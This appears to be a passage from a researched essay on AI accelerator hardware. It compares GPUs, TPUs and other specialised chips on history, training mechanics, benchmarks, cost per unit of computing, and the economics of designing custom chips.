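Workstations had not caught up with the CNAPS on pure neural arithmetic, at least on paper. Adaptive Solutions had claimed more than a billion weight updates per second in 1991, almost 60 times the IBM's rate in 1995. But customers' programs also did other work. UC Berkeley's *Construction of a Connectionist Network Supercomputer* (1997), the final report of the project behind the SPERT-II, explains that speech recognisers spent a large part of their time preparing the sound and working out the most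 likely sequence of words, which neural hardware could not speed up. The Berkeley group called this limit "Amdahl's Law for Neurocomputing".

If neural arithmetic takes 80% of a program's time, for example, making it 2,400 times faster speeds up the whole program only fivefold. Ordinary processors improving by 48% a year would then catch up in four years instead of about 20. This applies mainly to running a finished recogniser, since training consists almost entirely of neural arithmetic. The CNAPS designers knew about the problem. *CNAPS* (Hammerstrom and Tahara, 1991) lists handling the work before and after the neural network among their goals. But the chip's simple processors suited a narrower range of programs than Berkeley's vector unit, which had a conventional processor beside it.

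Small design teams also had to use old manufacturing technology. Rückert and Merényi recall in *Parallel Neural Hardware* that these teams were one or two generations behind the big semiconductor companies and could not match their mass-production prices. Berkeley's 1995 chip had about 731,000 transistors, while Intel's Pentium Pro, released the same year, had 5.5 million.

But old technology cannot be the whole explanation, since Intel and Siemens did not have this disadvantage and their neural chips failed too. There were also few buyers. In 1993 Adaptive Solutions brought out a smaller CNAPS for $35,000. The entry price had fallen by more than a third, but the price per processor had more than doubled. Tech Monitor noted that the company now advertised the CNAPS as a cheap parallel computer, because neural networks had gone out of fashion.

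Lack of capital did more to cause delays than to decide the outcome. Tech Monitor reported that the firm manufacturing the CNAPS chip went out of business shortly before the launch, but Adaptive Solutions hired four of its staff and expected to lose only a couple of months. Weak demand did more harm, because it left no money for new versions while PC processors improved every year. By 2002, those processors ran at more than a gigahertz, and Omondi and Rajapakse treated the failure of neural computers as settled.

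### The hardware lottery

Neural networks returned to favour around 2012, running on chips designed for video games. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. An idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure for decades. Her main example is neural networks, whose principal training methods existed by the 1980s. Ordinary processors were too slow to show what the networks could do, and fast enough chips became available largely by luck, because gamers had paid for them.

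The speed difference was large. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, notes that in 2012 Google was training networks on tens of thousands of CPU cores, while AlexNet, the image recogniser that began the deep-learning boom, was trained on two GPUs. The comparison is rough because the two groups were training different networks.

Hooker expects specialised AI chips to make the hardware lottery harsher. A researcher whose idea needs different hardware may now have to pay tens of millions of dollars for a new chip, or accept that the idea will run slowly and look worse than it is.

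The post *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) replies that the winning methods were not arbitrary. It argues that brains and artificial networks share the same basic principles of learning, which engineers adapt to whatever hardware they have. Its best evidence is that almost all machine-learning research before 2012 ran on CPUs. If the available hardware had determined which methods won, those suited to CPUs should have stayed dominant, but researchers moved to GPUs instead. The post acknowledges that its case is overstated for effect.

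CNAPS also complicates Hooker's argument. From 1991 anyone with $55,000 could buy hardware made for neural networks, but its availability did not make neural networks successful. However, most researchers could not afford it, and the large collections of images and text that later networks learned from did not yet exist. Hooker is therefore more convincing on why neural networks took so long to succeed than on why they eventually did. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly treats the hardware lottery as an explanation of which ideas became cheap and convenient enough to dominate, not as proof that the losing ideas were better.

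Software can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) encourages language researchers to write software for hardware that is not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build it.

### The start-ups that met the GPU

After GPUs made neural networks practical, investors put billions of dollars into companies that promised to run these networks better. These five are among the best known.

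| Company | Original product | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nervana | Chips for training | Intel bought it in 2016 and ended its training chip in early 2020 |
| Graphcore | A chip with over 1,000 independent cores | SoftBank of Japan bought it in July 2024 |
| SambaNova | Systems for training and inference | It cut staff and turned to inference in 2025, then raised $350 million in February 2026 |
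| Groq | Very fast inference | Nvidia licensed its technology and hired its founder in December 2025, reportedly for $20 billion |
| Cerebras | Wafer-sized chips for training | OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy more than $10 billion of computing, mainly for inference |

Spending on AI hardware was rising faster than ever, so falling demand cannot explain the failures this time. A lack of capital cannot explain Graphcore's failure either, because the company had raised about $700 million. But in 2022 its revenue was $2.7 million and it lost more than $200 million. In roughly the same year, Nvidia sold about $15 billion of data-centre products.

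Graphcore struggled mostly because GPUs improved. When the company started in 2016, GPUs had no circuits specifically for multiplying matrices. Nvidia added them in 2017 with the V100, which had a peak speed of 125 teraflops in the low-precision arithmetic used for training. Graphcore's second chip reached 250 teraflops in 2020, but Nvidia's A100 reached 312 the same year. By 2022 the H100 was at almost 1,000, about eight times the V100's speed. GPUs had therefore improved by roughly 50% a year, as fast as workstations had in the early 1990s. But the H100 cost much more than the V100, so the gain per dollar was considerably smaller.

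Hooker's argument helps explain why Graphcore never found a large group of customers for whom its design was clearly better. The chip's independent cores suited irregular calculations, in which different parts of a network do different things. But researchers adopted the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which consists mainly of large, regular matrix multiplications. GPUs were very good at these and already had the software. Graphcore had to persuade each customer to adapt programs to an unfamiliar chip, and could promise little in return.

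Nervana's case was different because Intel had plenty of money and its own factories. Intel announced the Nervana training processor in 2019, and Packt's *Neural networks and machine learning architectures* describes it as a miniature supercomputer. That December, Intel paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, which made a competing AI chip, and dropped the Nervana training line within weeks. Nervana lost directly to another specialised design, although neither took much of the training market from Nvidia.

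Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova lasted longer, largely because they either started with inference or moved towards it. Customers who need answers very quickly may pay extra for a chip that produces them several times as fast as a GPU. The Groq agreement resembles AMD's purchase of Taalas, since in both cases a GPU maker paid for a specialised inference design instead of waiting to overtake it.

The record of these companies is good evidence that data-centre GPUs can withstand competition from specialised AI chips. But it is little evidence of whether PC processors or gaming GPUs could replace both, because none of the companies lost to a cheap mass-market chip.

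### What the survivors had in common

Google began using its first TPU in 2015, at about the time the start-ups were forming. That chip could only run trained networks, but the second version, in 2017, could also train them, and by 2025 Google had reached the seventh. Google used each version in its own search, translation and advertising services from the first day, so it could justify the next one without first winning outside customers.

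Google's own need for the chips, more than its money, separates the TPU from most of the failures. Texas Instruments, Siemens and Intel could all have paid for several more generations of Lisp or neural hardware, but they had no comparable need for it. Cerebras was independent, but it too relied on very large customers. G42 of Abu Dhabi alone supplied 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024.

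YouTube's video chip is another specialised design that has remained in use at Google. According to Computer Architecture Today, its designers put into hardware only the parts of video processing that required a lot of computation and seldom changed. The TPU has benefited from similar stability, because matrix multiplication remained the main task when the image networks of 2015 gave way to the transformer. By contrast, the Berkeley group's algorithms kept changing as its research progressed in the early 1990s, so it gave up the idea of an extremely specialised chip and built a programmable vector processor.

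The GPU began as a specialised chip and survived by becoming more general. Nvidia made its graphics processors programmable enough for scientific work years before AlexNet. In their blog post, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind want today's AI chips to develop in the same direction. Their test is whether hardware can adapt to new approaches as they emerge; if it cannot, they consider it too specialised. Symbolics' machines would have passed, since they could run Fortran, C and Ada as well as Lisp, but hardly anyone wanted to pay Symbolics' prices to run Fortran.

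## How GPUs and specialised AI chips differ in training a model

GPUs and TPUs both spend most of a training run multiplying matrices. A language model represents each token of text as a row of several thousand numbers. Each layer multiplies these rows by its weights and passes the results to the next.

### What a training step computes

Suppose that X is a matrix with one row per token, and W is the matrix of one layer's weights. A training step has four stages:

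1. In the forward pass, the layer calculates XW. The last layer's results become the model's predictions of the next token at each point in the text.
2. The program compares the predictions with the real text and calculates an error.
3. In the backward pass, the layer receives a matrix G, which gives the effect on the error of a small change in each of its outputs. Multiplying G by W produces the matrix that the previous layer needs. Multiplying X by G gives the effect of each weight. (The program first swaps rows and columns where necessary.)
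4. The program adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

With 4,096 tokens and a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, each of the three multiplications takes 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. Adjusting each of the 16.8 million weights takes perhaps a dozen operations, or 0.2 billion in all, about 0.05% of the total.

The work in a network other than matrix multiplication, such as rescaling each row of numbers, involves little arithmetic but can take a lot of time. Ivanov and colleagues (2021), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, measured the training of Google's language model BERT on an Nvidia V100. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast matrix unit would have made training only 2.6 times as fast. Programmers have since reduced the time spent on the other work by combining several small steps,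 so that the numbers stay on the chip between them.

### Operations per byte

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes 2n³ operations on 3n² numbers, counting the results. If each number takes up b bytes and crosses the link to main memory only once, then

operations per byte = 2n³ / (3n² × b) = 2n / (3b)

For n = 4,096 and 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, that makes 1,365 operations per byte. Adding two rows of 64-bit numbers, the case that worried McCalpin in 1989, takes one operation for every 24 bytes.

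The high figure depends on reusing each input, which takes part in 4,096 multiplications. A chip that fetched both inputs from main memory for every multiplication would move 275 gigabytes instead of 101 megabytes. On Rubin, Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU, that would take at least 12.5 milliseconds, about 360 times as long as the 34 microseconds the arithmetic takes at the peak speed Nvidia gives for 16-bit numbers. CPUs, GPUs and TPUs all avoid these repeated fetches, in different ways.

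### One multiplication on three processors

On a CPU, a well-written program splits the matrices into blocks that fit in the cache, as the tuned LINPACK programs did. The core then copies a few hundred numbers at a time into its registers, the tiny memories that feed the arithmetic units. One vector instruction can multiply 16 pairs of 32-bit numbers and add the products to 16 running sums.

Much of the energy goes into handling instructions and moving data rather than arithmetic. Horowitz (2014) estimated in *Computing's Energy Problem* that an ordinary instruction on a chip of about 2010 used around 70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while adding two whole numbers used 0.1. Reading 64 bits from main memory used more than 1,000 picojoules. Vector instructions spread the energy used by each instruction over more numbers, but the core still has to fetch, decode and schedule a new instruction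 for every 16 multiplications.

A GPU consists of many small processors, each with its own fast memory. To multiply two matrices, each processor copies a tile (a small block) of each matrix from the GPU's main memory and multiplies the tiles in its tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying small matrices. The running sums stay beside the tensor cores until the block of results is complete. While one group of threads waits for its next tile, the processor switches to another group whose data is ready.

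Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, had 640 tensor cores, each of which multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices per clock cycle, a task that takes 64 multiply-and-add steps. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has estimated that handling an instruction and fetching its numbers uses about 30 picojoules. That is 20 times the energy of a single 16-bit multiply-and-add, but only about a quarter of the energy of a tensor-core instruction that does 64 of them. On the H100 of 2022, one instruction could start up to 262,144 multiply-and-adds.

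The TPU uses a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each hold one weight. Inputs move across the grid from left to right, and sums move down it. Take a grid of four cells with the weights 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, and multiply the inputs 5 and 6 by it:

| Tick | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = 23 | |
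| 3 | | | | 10 + 6 × 4 = 34 |

The answers, 23 and 34, come out at the bottom. The next pair of inputs enters at tick 2, so in a long calculation every cell is busy. An array of 256 by 256 cells does 65,536 multiply-and-add steps per tick, but takes in only 256 numbers and delivers only 256 sums. The array reads each input once and uses it in 256 cells, and no cell has to fetch an instruction or look up a register.

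A large on-chip memory holds the inputs. The compiler determines in advance what to store there, whereas a CPU's cache selects data based on recent use. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes a similar arrangement for Trainium3, with two levels of on-chip memory between the main memory and the arithmetic units. Planning storage in advance requires less circuitry, but it works best if the program does the same thing every time.

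### The first TPU

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) reports Google's measurements of its first TPU, which ran already trained networks 15 to 30 times as fast as a contemporary CPU or GPU, with 30 to 80 times the peak performance per watt. No later comparison between specialised AI chips and GPUs has shown ratios close to these.

The GPU was half of an Nvidia K80 board, a product for scientific computing with no tensor cores and no fast 8-bit arithmetic. The TPU had about 25 times as many multipliers, which could be small because they handled only 8-bit whole numbers. The TPU's weak point was its memory, and according to the paper, it would have run three times as fast with the K80's memory.

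Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied in April 2017 that the newer P40, a GPU with 8-bit arithmetic, ran networks twice as fast as the TPU. That was Nvidia's own estimate, but much of the TPU's advantage did come from 8-bit arithmetic, which a GPU could also use. The first TPU could not train networks, so its results are weak evidence about training.

### Current chips on paper

Manufacturers give peak speeds for several number formats. Formats with fewer bits per number need smaller multipliers and move less data, but they are less precise. The next table gives the manufacturers' own figures for recent chips in petaflops (thousands of teraflops). The figures come from NVIDIA, Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, Heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, Futurum's *Google Debuts Ironwood TPU to Drive Inference-Focused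 AI Architecture at Scale* and AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025).

| Chip | Peak speed (petaflops) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 at 8 bits, 35 at 4 bits | 288 | 22 |
| Google TPU 8t | 12.6 at 4 bits | 216 | 6.5 |
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | 4.6 at 8 bits | 192 | 7.2 |
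| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.5 at 8 bits | 144 | 4.9 |

The GPU, Rubin, is now the fastest of the four chips. At 8 bits it has almost four times the peak speed of Ironwood and seven times that of Trainium3, both of which came out earlier. At 4 bits it has 2.8 times the peak speed of the TPU 8t, which Google announced in April 2026. But these comparisons are per chip, and chips differ in size and price. Rubin combines two large pieces of silicon in one package, and a buyer could spend the money for one Rubin on several cheaper chips.

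The chips have similar ratios of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth. To keep its arithmetic units busy at 8 bits, Rubin has to do about 800 operations for each byte it reads from memory, Ironwood about 640 and Trainium3 about 510. All three are therefore well suited to large matrices but not to work like McCalpin's.

Amazon expects Trainium4 to have ten times the computing performance of Trainium3, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). But Trainium4 will not arrive until the second half of 2027, and Nvidia will probably have a faster GPU by then too.

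### Measured training times

MLPerf Training, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed level of accuracy. NVIDIA (2026) reports that in the November 2026 round, Rubin did 1.4 to 2 times as much work per GPU as its predecessor, the GB300. The biggest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, which 1,024 Rubin GPUs trained to the required accuracy in about four minutes.

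Specialised chips have far fewer published results. Koparkar (2026), writing for Nvidia in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, points out that only Nvidia's platform had results on all seven benchmarks. Google (2026) published ten results, some from Ironwood and others from Nvidia GPUs that it rents out. In the spring 2025 round, Google entered a TPU in only one benchmark, image generation, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*.

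Entering is voluntary, so a missing result does not mean that a chip is slow. Google trained Gemini 3, one of the leading models of late 2025, entirely on TPUs. The results suggest that a customer can run an unfamiliar model on a GPU with less preparation. They don't account for price, because a system can win by using more chips or more expensive ones.

### Cost and energy

*TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, contains the best-known cost estimates. The estimated total cost of owning an Ironwood chip is about 44% lower for Google than that of owning Nvidia's GB200, and the chip's peak speed is about 10% lower. Google would therefore get about 1.6 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar (0.9/0.56). A large outside customer, paying about 30% less than for a GB200, would get about 1.3 times as much.

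These ratios do not measure the gain from specialisation. Patel and his co-authors say the TPU costs less because Google pays Broadcom, which helps build it, a smaller profit margin than Nvidia earns on a whole GPU system. If Nvidia cut its prices, the gap could shrink without any change to either chip.

Real programs also fall well short of peak speed. Patel and colleagues suggest 30% of the peak as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia GPUs. Even in tests with ideal matrices, GPUs of the H100's generation reached only about 80%, because they could not get enough power to hold their highest clock speed. Patel's firm expects TPUs to do better in skilled hands. According to The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI*, the firm's model suggests that outside customers could pay 30% to 50% less per useful operation. That would mean 1.4 to 2 times as much training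 per dollar, but no one has published matching training runs on the two kinds of chip to check this forecast.

The closest thing to an independent test covers inference rather than training. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, September 2026) compared Ironwood with two Nvidia GPUs on the open model Qwen3.5, with help from Google's engineers. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood and $0.222 on the B200, the cheaper of the two GPUs. At a slower setting, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar. It was rarely faster in absolute terms, and the GPUs had the advantage when they used 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood cannot process directly.

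At that slower setting, SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* also gives the advantage at Google's own cost, which is 77% instead of 50%. The hardware and the test were the same, so more than a third of the larger figure comes from using Google's cost instead of an external customer's.

The gap in energy use has narrowed even more. In a 2023 paper on the TPU v4, Google engineers reported that it was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 in systems of similar size and used 1.3 to 1.9 times less power. According to the chip analysis site XPU.pub, Ironwood needs about as much power as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and has similar peak 8-bit performance. On paper, it therefore has little or no energy advantage.

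The largest customers still buy both kinds of chip. Anthropic has trained models on TPUs and other hardware. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon, which designs Trainium, plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years. Shortages explain some of this, since a company that cannot get enough of one chip will take the other, and some of Amazon's customers ask for GPUs. But if specialised chips cost a tenth as much for the same training, their designers would have a strong reason to steer customers away from GPUs.

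### How GPUs absorbed the TPU's advantages

Microprocessors gained vector instructions about 20 years after Cray's first vector computer, but GPUs gained matrix units only about two years after Google started using the first TPU. Nvidia could add these units, called tensor cores, quickly because they fitted into processors that already handled many numbers at once, and because its AI customers were ready to pay for them.

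Short number formats also spread from specialised chips to GPUs. Google introduced bfloat16, a 16-bit format for neural networks, with its early TPUs. It covers the same range as a 32-bit number but has 8 significant binary digits instead of 24. Since the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits, a bfloat16 multiplier needs about a ninth of the circuitry of a 32-bit one. Nvidia added the format to the A100 in 2020.

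GPUs then took the lead in supporting lower-precision numbers. The H100 could process 8-bit floating-point numbers in 2022, three years before the Ironwood TPU could. Blackwell added 4-bit numbers, which TPUs did not support until their eighth generation. A 4-bit number can take only 15 different values, so the formats used for training give each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. AMD (2026) reported training both language models in the June MLPerf round with a format of this type, so the technique is not exclusive to Nvidia.

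Dally has estimated what made inference on Nvidia's GPUs a thousand times faster over ten years. Shorter numbers account for a factor of 16, more complex instructions, including those for matrices, for 12.5, better manufacturing for only 2.5, and skipping zeros for 2. These are Nvidia's figures for its own products, and very short numbers speed up inference more than training. Still, the figures suggest that GPUs improved mostly by becoming more specialised.

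A CPU is much further behind. A processor with 128 cores at 3 gigahertz, each with two 16-number vector units, has a peak of about 25 teraflops for 32-bit numbers. Rubin's peak for 16-bit numbers is 4,000 teraflops, 160 times as much. Intel began adding matrix units to its server processors in 2023, so some CPUs now have a higher peak, but they are still much further from Rubin than a TPU is.

### When model designs change

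A chip designed around one type of model could lose its value if researchers moved to another. Researchers later moved away from the networks the first TPU served. According to Google's 2017 paper, simple layered networks made up 61% of that chip's workload, and recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, made up 29%. By October 2022, according to the TPU v4 paper, transformers accounted for 57% of the training on TPU v4 and recurrent networks for 2%.

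TPUs adapted well to transformers, which process all the words in a training passage together and so give the matrix units larger matrices to work on. Their balance between arithmetic and memory was less suitable. Patel and colleagues explain that until 2023 Google's main AI workload was recommending search results and advertisements, which involves looking up entries in huge tables and needs little arithmetic for each byte of data. Google had therefore given its TPUs much less arithmetic capacity than Nvidia's best GPUs. This did not make the designs obsolete, but Google needed two more generations to catch up. The first, Trillium, nearly matched the H100's peak speed, but two years later.

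Expert models make it harder to keep a chip busy. They divide a layer's weights among many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most layers and picks eight for each token, so a batch of 8,192 tokens gives each expert an average of 256. At 8 bits, the first multiplication in an expert then does about 440 operations per byte, compared with about 2,670 if all the tokens used the same weights. The lower figure is not enough to keep either Rubin or Ironwood fully busy. Developers compensate by collecting tokens from many chips for each expert, which shifts some of the load to the network.

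Uneven groups cause extra trouble for a large systolic array. The first TPU took 256 ticks to load a new block of weights. If an expert receives only 100 tokens, they pass through in about 100 ticks, and the array then sits idle until the next block loads. Ibarra and colleagues describe how Google's engineers had to reshape such groups to suit the TPU's matrix units, as part of hundreds of hours of work on one model. With Trillium, Google enlarged the array from 128 by 128 cells to 256 by 256, which helped to double the chip's peak speed, but a matrix only 128 numbers wide leaves half of the larger array idle.

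Model designers also adapt to the chips they have. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, an interview on the site of the investor Sequoia Capital, Patel argues that DeepSeek shaped its experts to suit Nvidia's H100 generation and that they run poorly on TPUs. If he is right, GPUs seem flexible partly because researchers design models on them, much as Hooker's hardware lottery would predict.

Recurrence has recently returned in models such as Qwen3.5. Many of its layers keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing tokens with one another as a transformer usually does. Each summary depends on the one before, much like the running total that vector instructions could not speed up. But the running totals of 64 numbers can also be calculated by multiplying the numbers by a 64-by-64 matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This takes 4,096 multiply-and-add steps instead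 of 63 additions, but a matrix unit is fast enough to make the extra work worthwhile. Researchers use a more elaborate version of this method to train such models in blocks.

Reinforcement learning changes the mix of work in training more than the mathematics. The model generates several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating the answers is inference, so the run needs hardware that is good at both inference and training. MLPerf's November round included a test of this kind of training. Google sells the TPU 8t for initial training and a second chip, the 8i, for generating text. A customer who buys too many of one may be able to use the extras only inefficiently for the other job, while a GPU owner can move the same chips between the two. Nvidia is moving in Google's direction, however, because its Rubin platform now includes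 a separate Groq chip, according to Tom's Hardware.

A move away from matrix multiplication would hurt both kinds of chip. Without its tensor cores, an H100 has a peak of 67 teraflops, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit matrix speed. It would still run the new models, and programmers would find it easier to use than a TPU, but much of the circuitry its owner had paid for would be idle.

### Why training differs from scientific computing

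Scientific programs in 1990 varied widely, and workstations first won the customers whose programs vectorised badly. Few customers who train models have such programs, because nearly all the arithmetic in every large model is matrix multiplication.

In the earlier example with 90% vector code, a workstation had to be 5.3 times as fast as the minisupercomputer's scalar processor to match the whole machine. For training, suppose that 99.8% of the work suits a matrix unit and that the unit is 100 times as fast as the CPU beside it. Amdahl's law then implies that a general-purpose processor would have to be 83 times as fast as that CPU to match the two together. This assumes that matrix operations take up roughly the same share of the CPU's time as they do of the total operations, which is more plausible for a CPU than for a GPU, because a GPU finishes matrix work so quickly.

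A CPU without matrix units therefore has little chance of repeating the workstation's success just by getting faster at everything. But because one operation dominates training, a specialised chip is also easier to copy. A minisupercomputer maker had to offer a good vector unit, a fast scalar processor and a wide memory to satisfy its varied customers. Nvidia removed most of the first TPU's advantage by adding one kind of circuit and a few number formats, and the makers of PC processors and gaming GPUs can add them too.

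## Who pays for the design of AI chips

In 1989 far more money was available to develop the next workstation than the next minisupercomputer. In 2026 most of the development money is available for data-centre accelerators. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Everything else Nvidia sells, including gaming GPUs, brought in $8.2 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

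Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research and development, were $9.2 billion for the quarter. At that rate, it would spend about $37 billion a year, twice Intel's average annual spending on research and factories in the decade to 2017. Gamers once funded the design of the chips that AI researchers used, but AI customers now pay for most of the design work that goes into gaming GPUs.

Mass-market chips still sell in far greater numbers, but this matters less than it did. If a tenth of the price of every chip goes towards the next design, a $40,000 accelerator contributes as much as a hundred $400 gaming chips.

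The reversal is not complete, because the $8.2 billion leaves out the PC and phone processors of Intel, AMD, Apple and others. Phone buyers also help to pay for the factories that make AI chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that nearly all leading AI chips come from TSMC, which also makes smartphone chips. But a shortage of buyers, which was the minisupercomputer's problem, is no longer a reason to expect AI accelerators to fall behind.

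### Chips, computing power and money

*AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, has the best public estimates for each family of chip. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak 8-bit speed with that of Nvidia's H100. The next table adds up its estimates for the third quarter of 2025.

| Designer | Chips shipped | Average price | Share of computing power | Share of spending |
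|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,032,000 | $38,300 | 61% | 77% |
| Google (TPU) | 781,000 | $4,600 | 20% | 7% |
| Amazon (Trainium) | 575,000 | $4,000 | 10% | 4% |
| Huawei (Ascend) | 200,000 | $18,800 | 3% | 7% |
| AMD | 114,000 | $18,100 | 5% | 4% |

Specialised AI chips (here the TPU, Trainium and Ascend) made up 58% of the chips, 34% of the computing power and 19% of the spending. A "market share" quoted for them is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is given.

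The prices are not quite comparable. Nvidia's is what customers pay, while Google's is what Google pays its partner Broadcom and excludes the cost of Google's own engineers. For most chips, the top of Epoch's range is about twice the bottom, and Epoch is least sure of the figures for Amazon.

A year later Google was receiving about the same number of chips, but much more powerful ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, about 2.5 times the power shipped a year earlier. Epoch estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold has also been growing 2.5-fold a year, so the TPU's share of that power has probably not changed much.

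Nvidia's current shipments are harder to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, computing makes up 80% to 85% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which would be $86 billion to $91 billion in the latest quarter. At $43,000 each, Epoch's price for the B300, that would equal about 2 million GPUs. The real number is probably lower if the newer Rubin costs more.

### The break-even for a custom chip

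A cloud company that needs accelerators can buy GPUs or pay for a custom chip, one designed for its own use. The custom chip is cheaper once the savings on each chip have covered the design cost:

break-even number = design cost / (w × GPU price − cost of custom chip)

Here w is the work one custom chip does, as a fraction of the work one GPU does.

Companies rarely publish the design cost of an AI chip, so this has to be an assumption. Thompson and Spanuth's $80 million for a chip on the newest process in 2018 is surely too low for a current accelerator with its software. The example below uses $1 billion for one generation, half of it for the chip and half for the software and the systems around it. The other assumptions are:

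- The custom chip matches Google's Ironwood, which costs Google $11,737 by Epoch's estimate and has the peak speed of 2.33 H100s.
- The alternative is Nvidia's B300, at $43,000, with the peak speed of 2.53 H100s. This makes w 0.92.
- Servers, buildings and electricity cost the same for the same amount of work.

Each custom chip then saves about $27,800, and the design pays for itself after 36,000 chips.

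| Change to the assumptions | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| None | 36,000 |
| The custom chip does only half as much work as the GPU | 102,000 |
| The design costs $3 billion | 108,000 |
| Nvidia halves its price | 124,000 |
| The design costs $3 billion and Nvidia halves its price | 373,000 |
| The custom chip does half the work and Nvidia halves its price | No number is enough |

The $3 billion case also covers a company that needs three attempts, at $1 billion each, to produce a chip worth using. Intel's experience with Nervana suggests that this could easily happen.

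At the late-2026 rate, Google receives 36,000 TPUs in about four days and 373,000 in about six weeks. A company that wants only 10,000 accelerators would add $100,000 in design costs to each chip, so it should buy GPUs.

Higher volume has increased spending on design more than it has reduced design's share of the price. According to Epoch, Google had bought about 2.3 million Trillium TPUs by early November 2025. Spread over those chips, a $1 billion design would add about $440 to each, or 11% of what Google paid Broadcom per chip. Design made up a similar share of the price of a Convex C-210 in the earlier example, at 15%, but Convex's design was assumed to cost $50 million, and Google could afford to spend twenty times as much.

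Most of the saving in this example comes from Nvidia's profit. Nvidia's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, was 74.8% in the latest quarter. If the B300 earns the average margin, it costs Nvidia about $10,800, slightly less than Google pays for an Ironwood. Nvidia could halve the price and still keep about half of the reduced price as gross profit.

### Captive buyers

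Convex had to find a customer for every machine it built, whereas a cloud company that designs its own chip has already decided to use it. By May 2026 every large cloud company was designing AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

These companies are also large enough to use the chips they design. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million H100s. That is a larger share than any university department or oil company ever had of the world's minisupercomputers.

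Nvidia depends on the same companies. In the latest quarter, large cloud companies, which can design substitutes for Nvidia's chips, supplied $60.1 billion, or 56%, of the revenue from its main business, data centres. Growth rates in secwatch.observer's summary imply that sales to these companies rose by about 71% over the year, while data-centre sales to everyone else almost tripled. The large cloud companies may be meeting more of their needs with their own chips, or newer cloud firms, which started from a much lower base, may be growing faster.

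A custom chip can save money even if its owner hardly uses it. SemiAnalysis argues that customers gain from TPUs "even before turning one on", because a credible alternative helps them negotiate with Nvidia. For a company that spends $10 billion on GPUs, a 10% discount would cover the $1 billion cost of designing a chip.

Selling to a captive buyer also has a disadvantage. Convex's customers ran benchmarks and bought something else if they did not like the results, which hurt Convex but gave it useful information about its machines. Managers at a cloud company can tell their own engineers to use the company's chip, and a mediocre design may last for years because nobody outside tests it. High shipments of a custom chip are therefore weaker evidence of quality than high sales of a GPU.

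Meta and Microsoft are at an earlier stage than Google and Amazon, and Epoch AI notes that they make far fewer chips of their own. An early design may well do only half as much work as the current GPU, in which case a company would need more than 100,000 chips to break even. Meta has also negotiated to use Google's TPUs, according to a report on MEXC, the site of a cryptocurrency exchange. It would have less reason to do that if it were confident in its own chip.

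### Selling to outsiders

Google used to keep its TPUs in its own data centres and rent out time on them. It now delivers some to selected customers' own buildings, according to inferencedraft's *TPUs Advance on Nvidia*. The largest outside customer is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In October 2025 Google and Anthropic confirmed a deal that SemiAnalysis had put at 1 million TPUs or more. According to the report on MEXC, Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs in two purchases.

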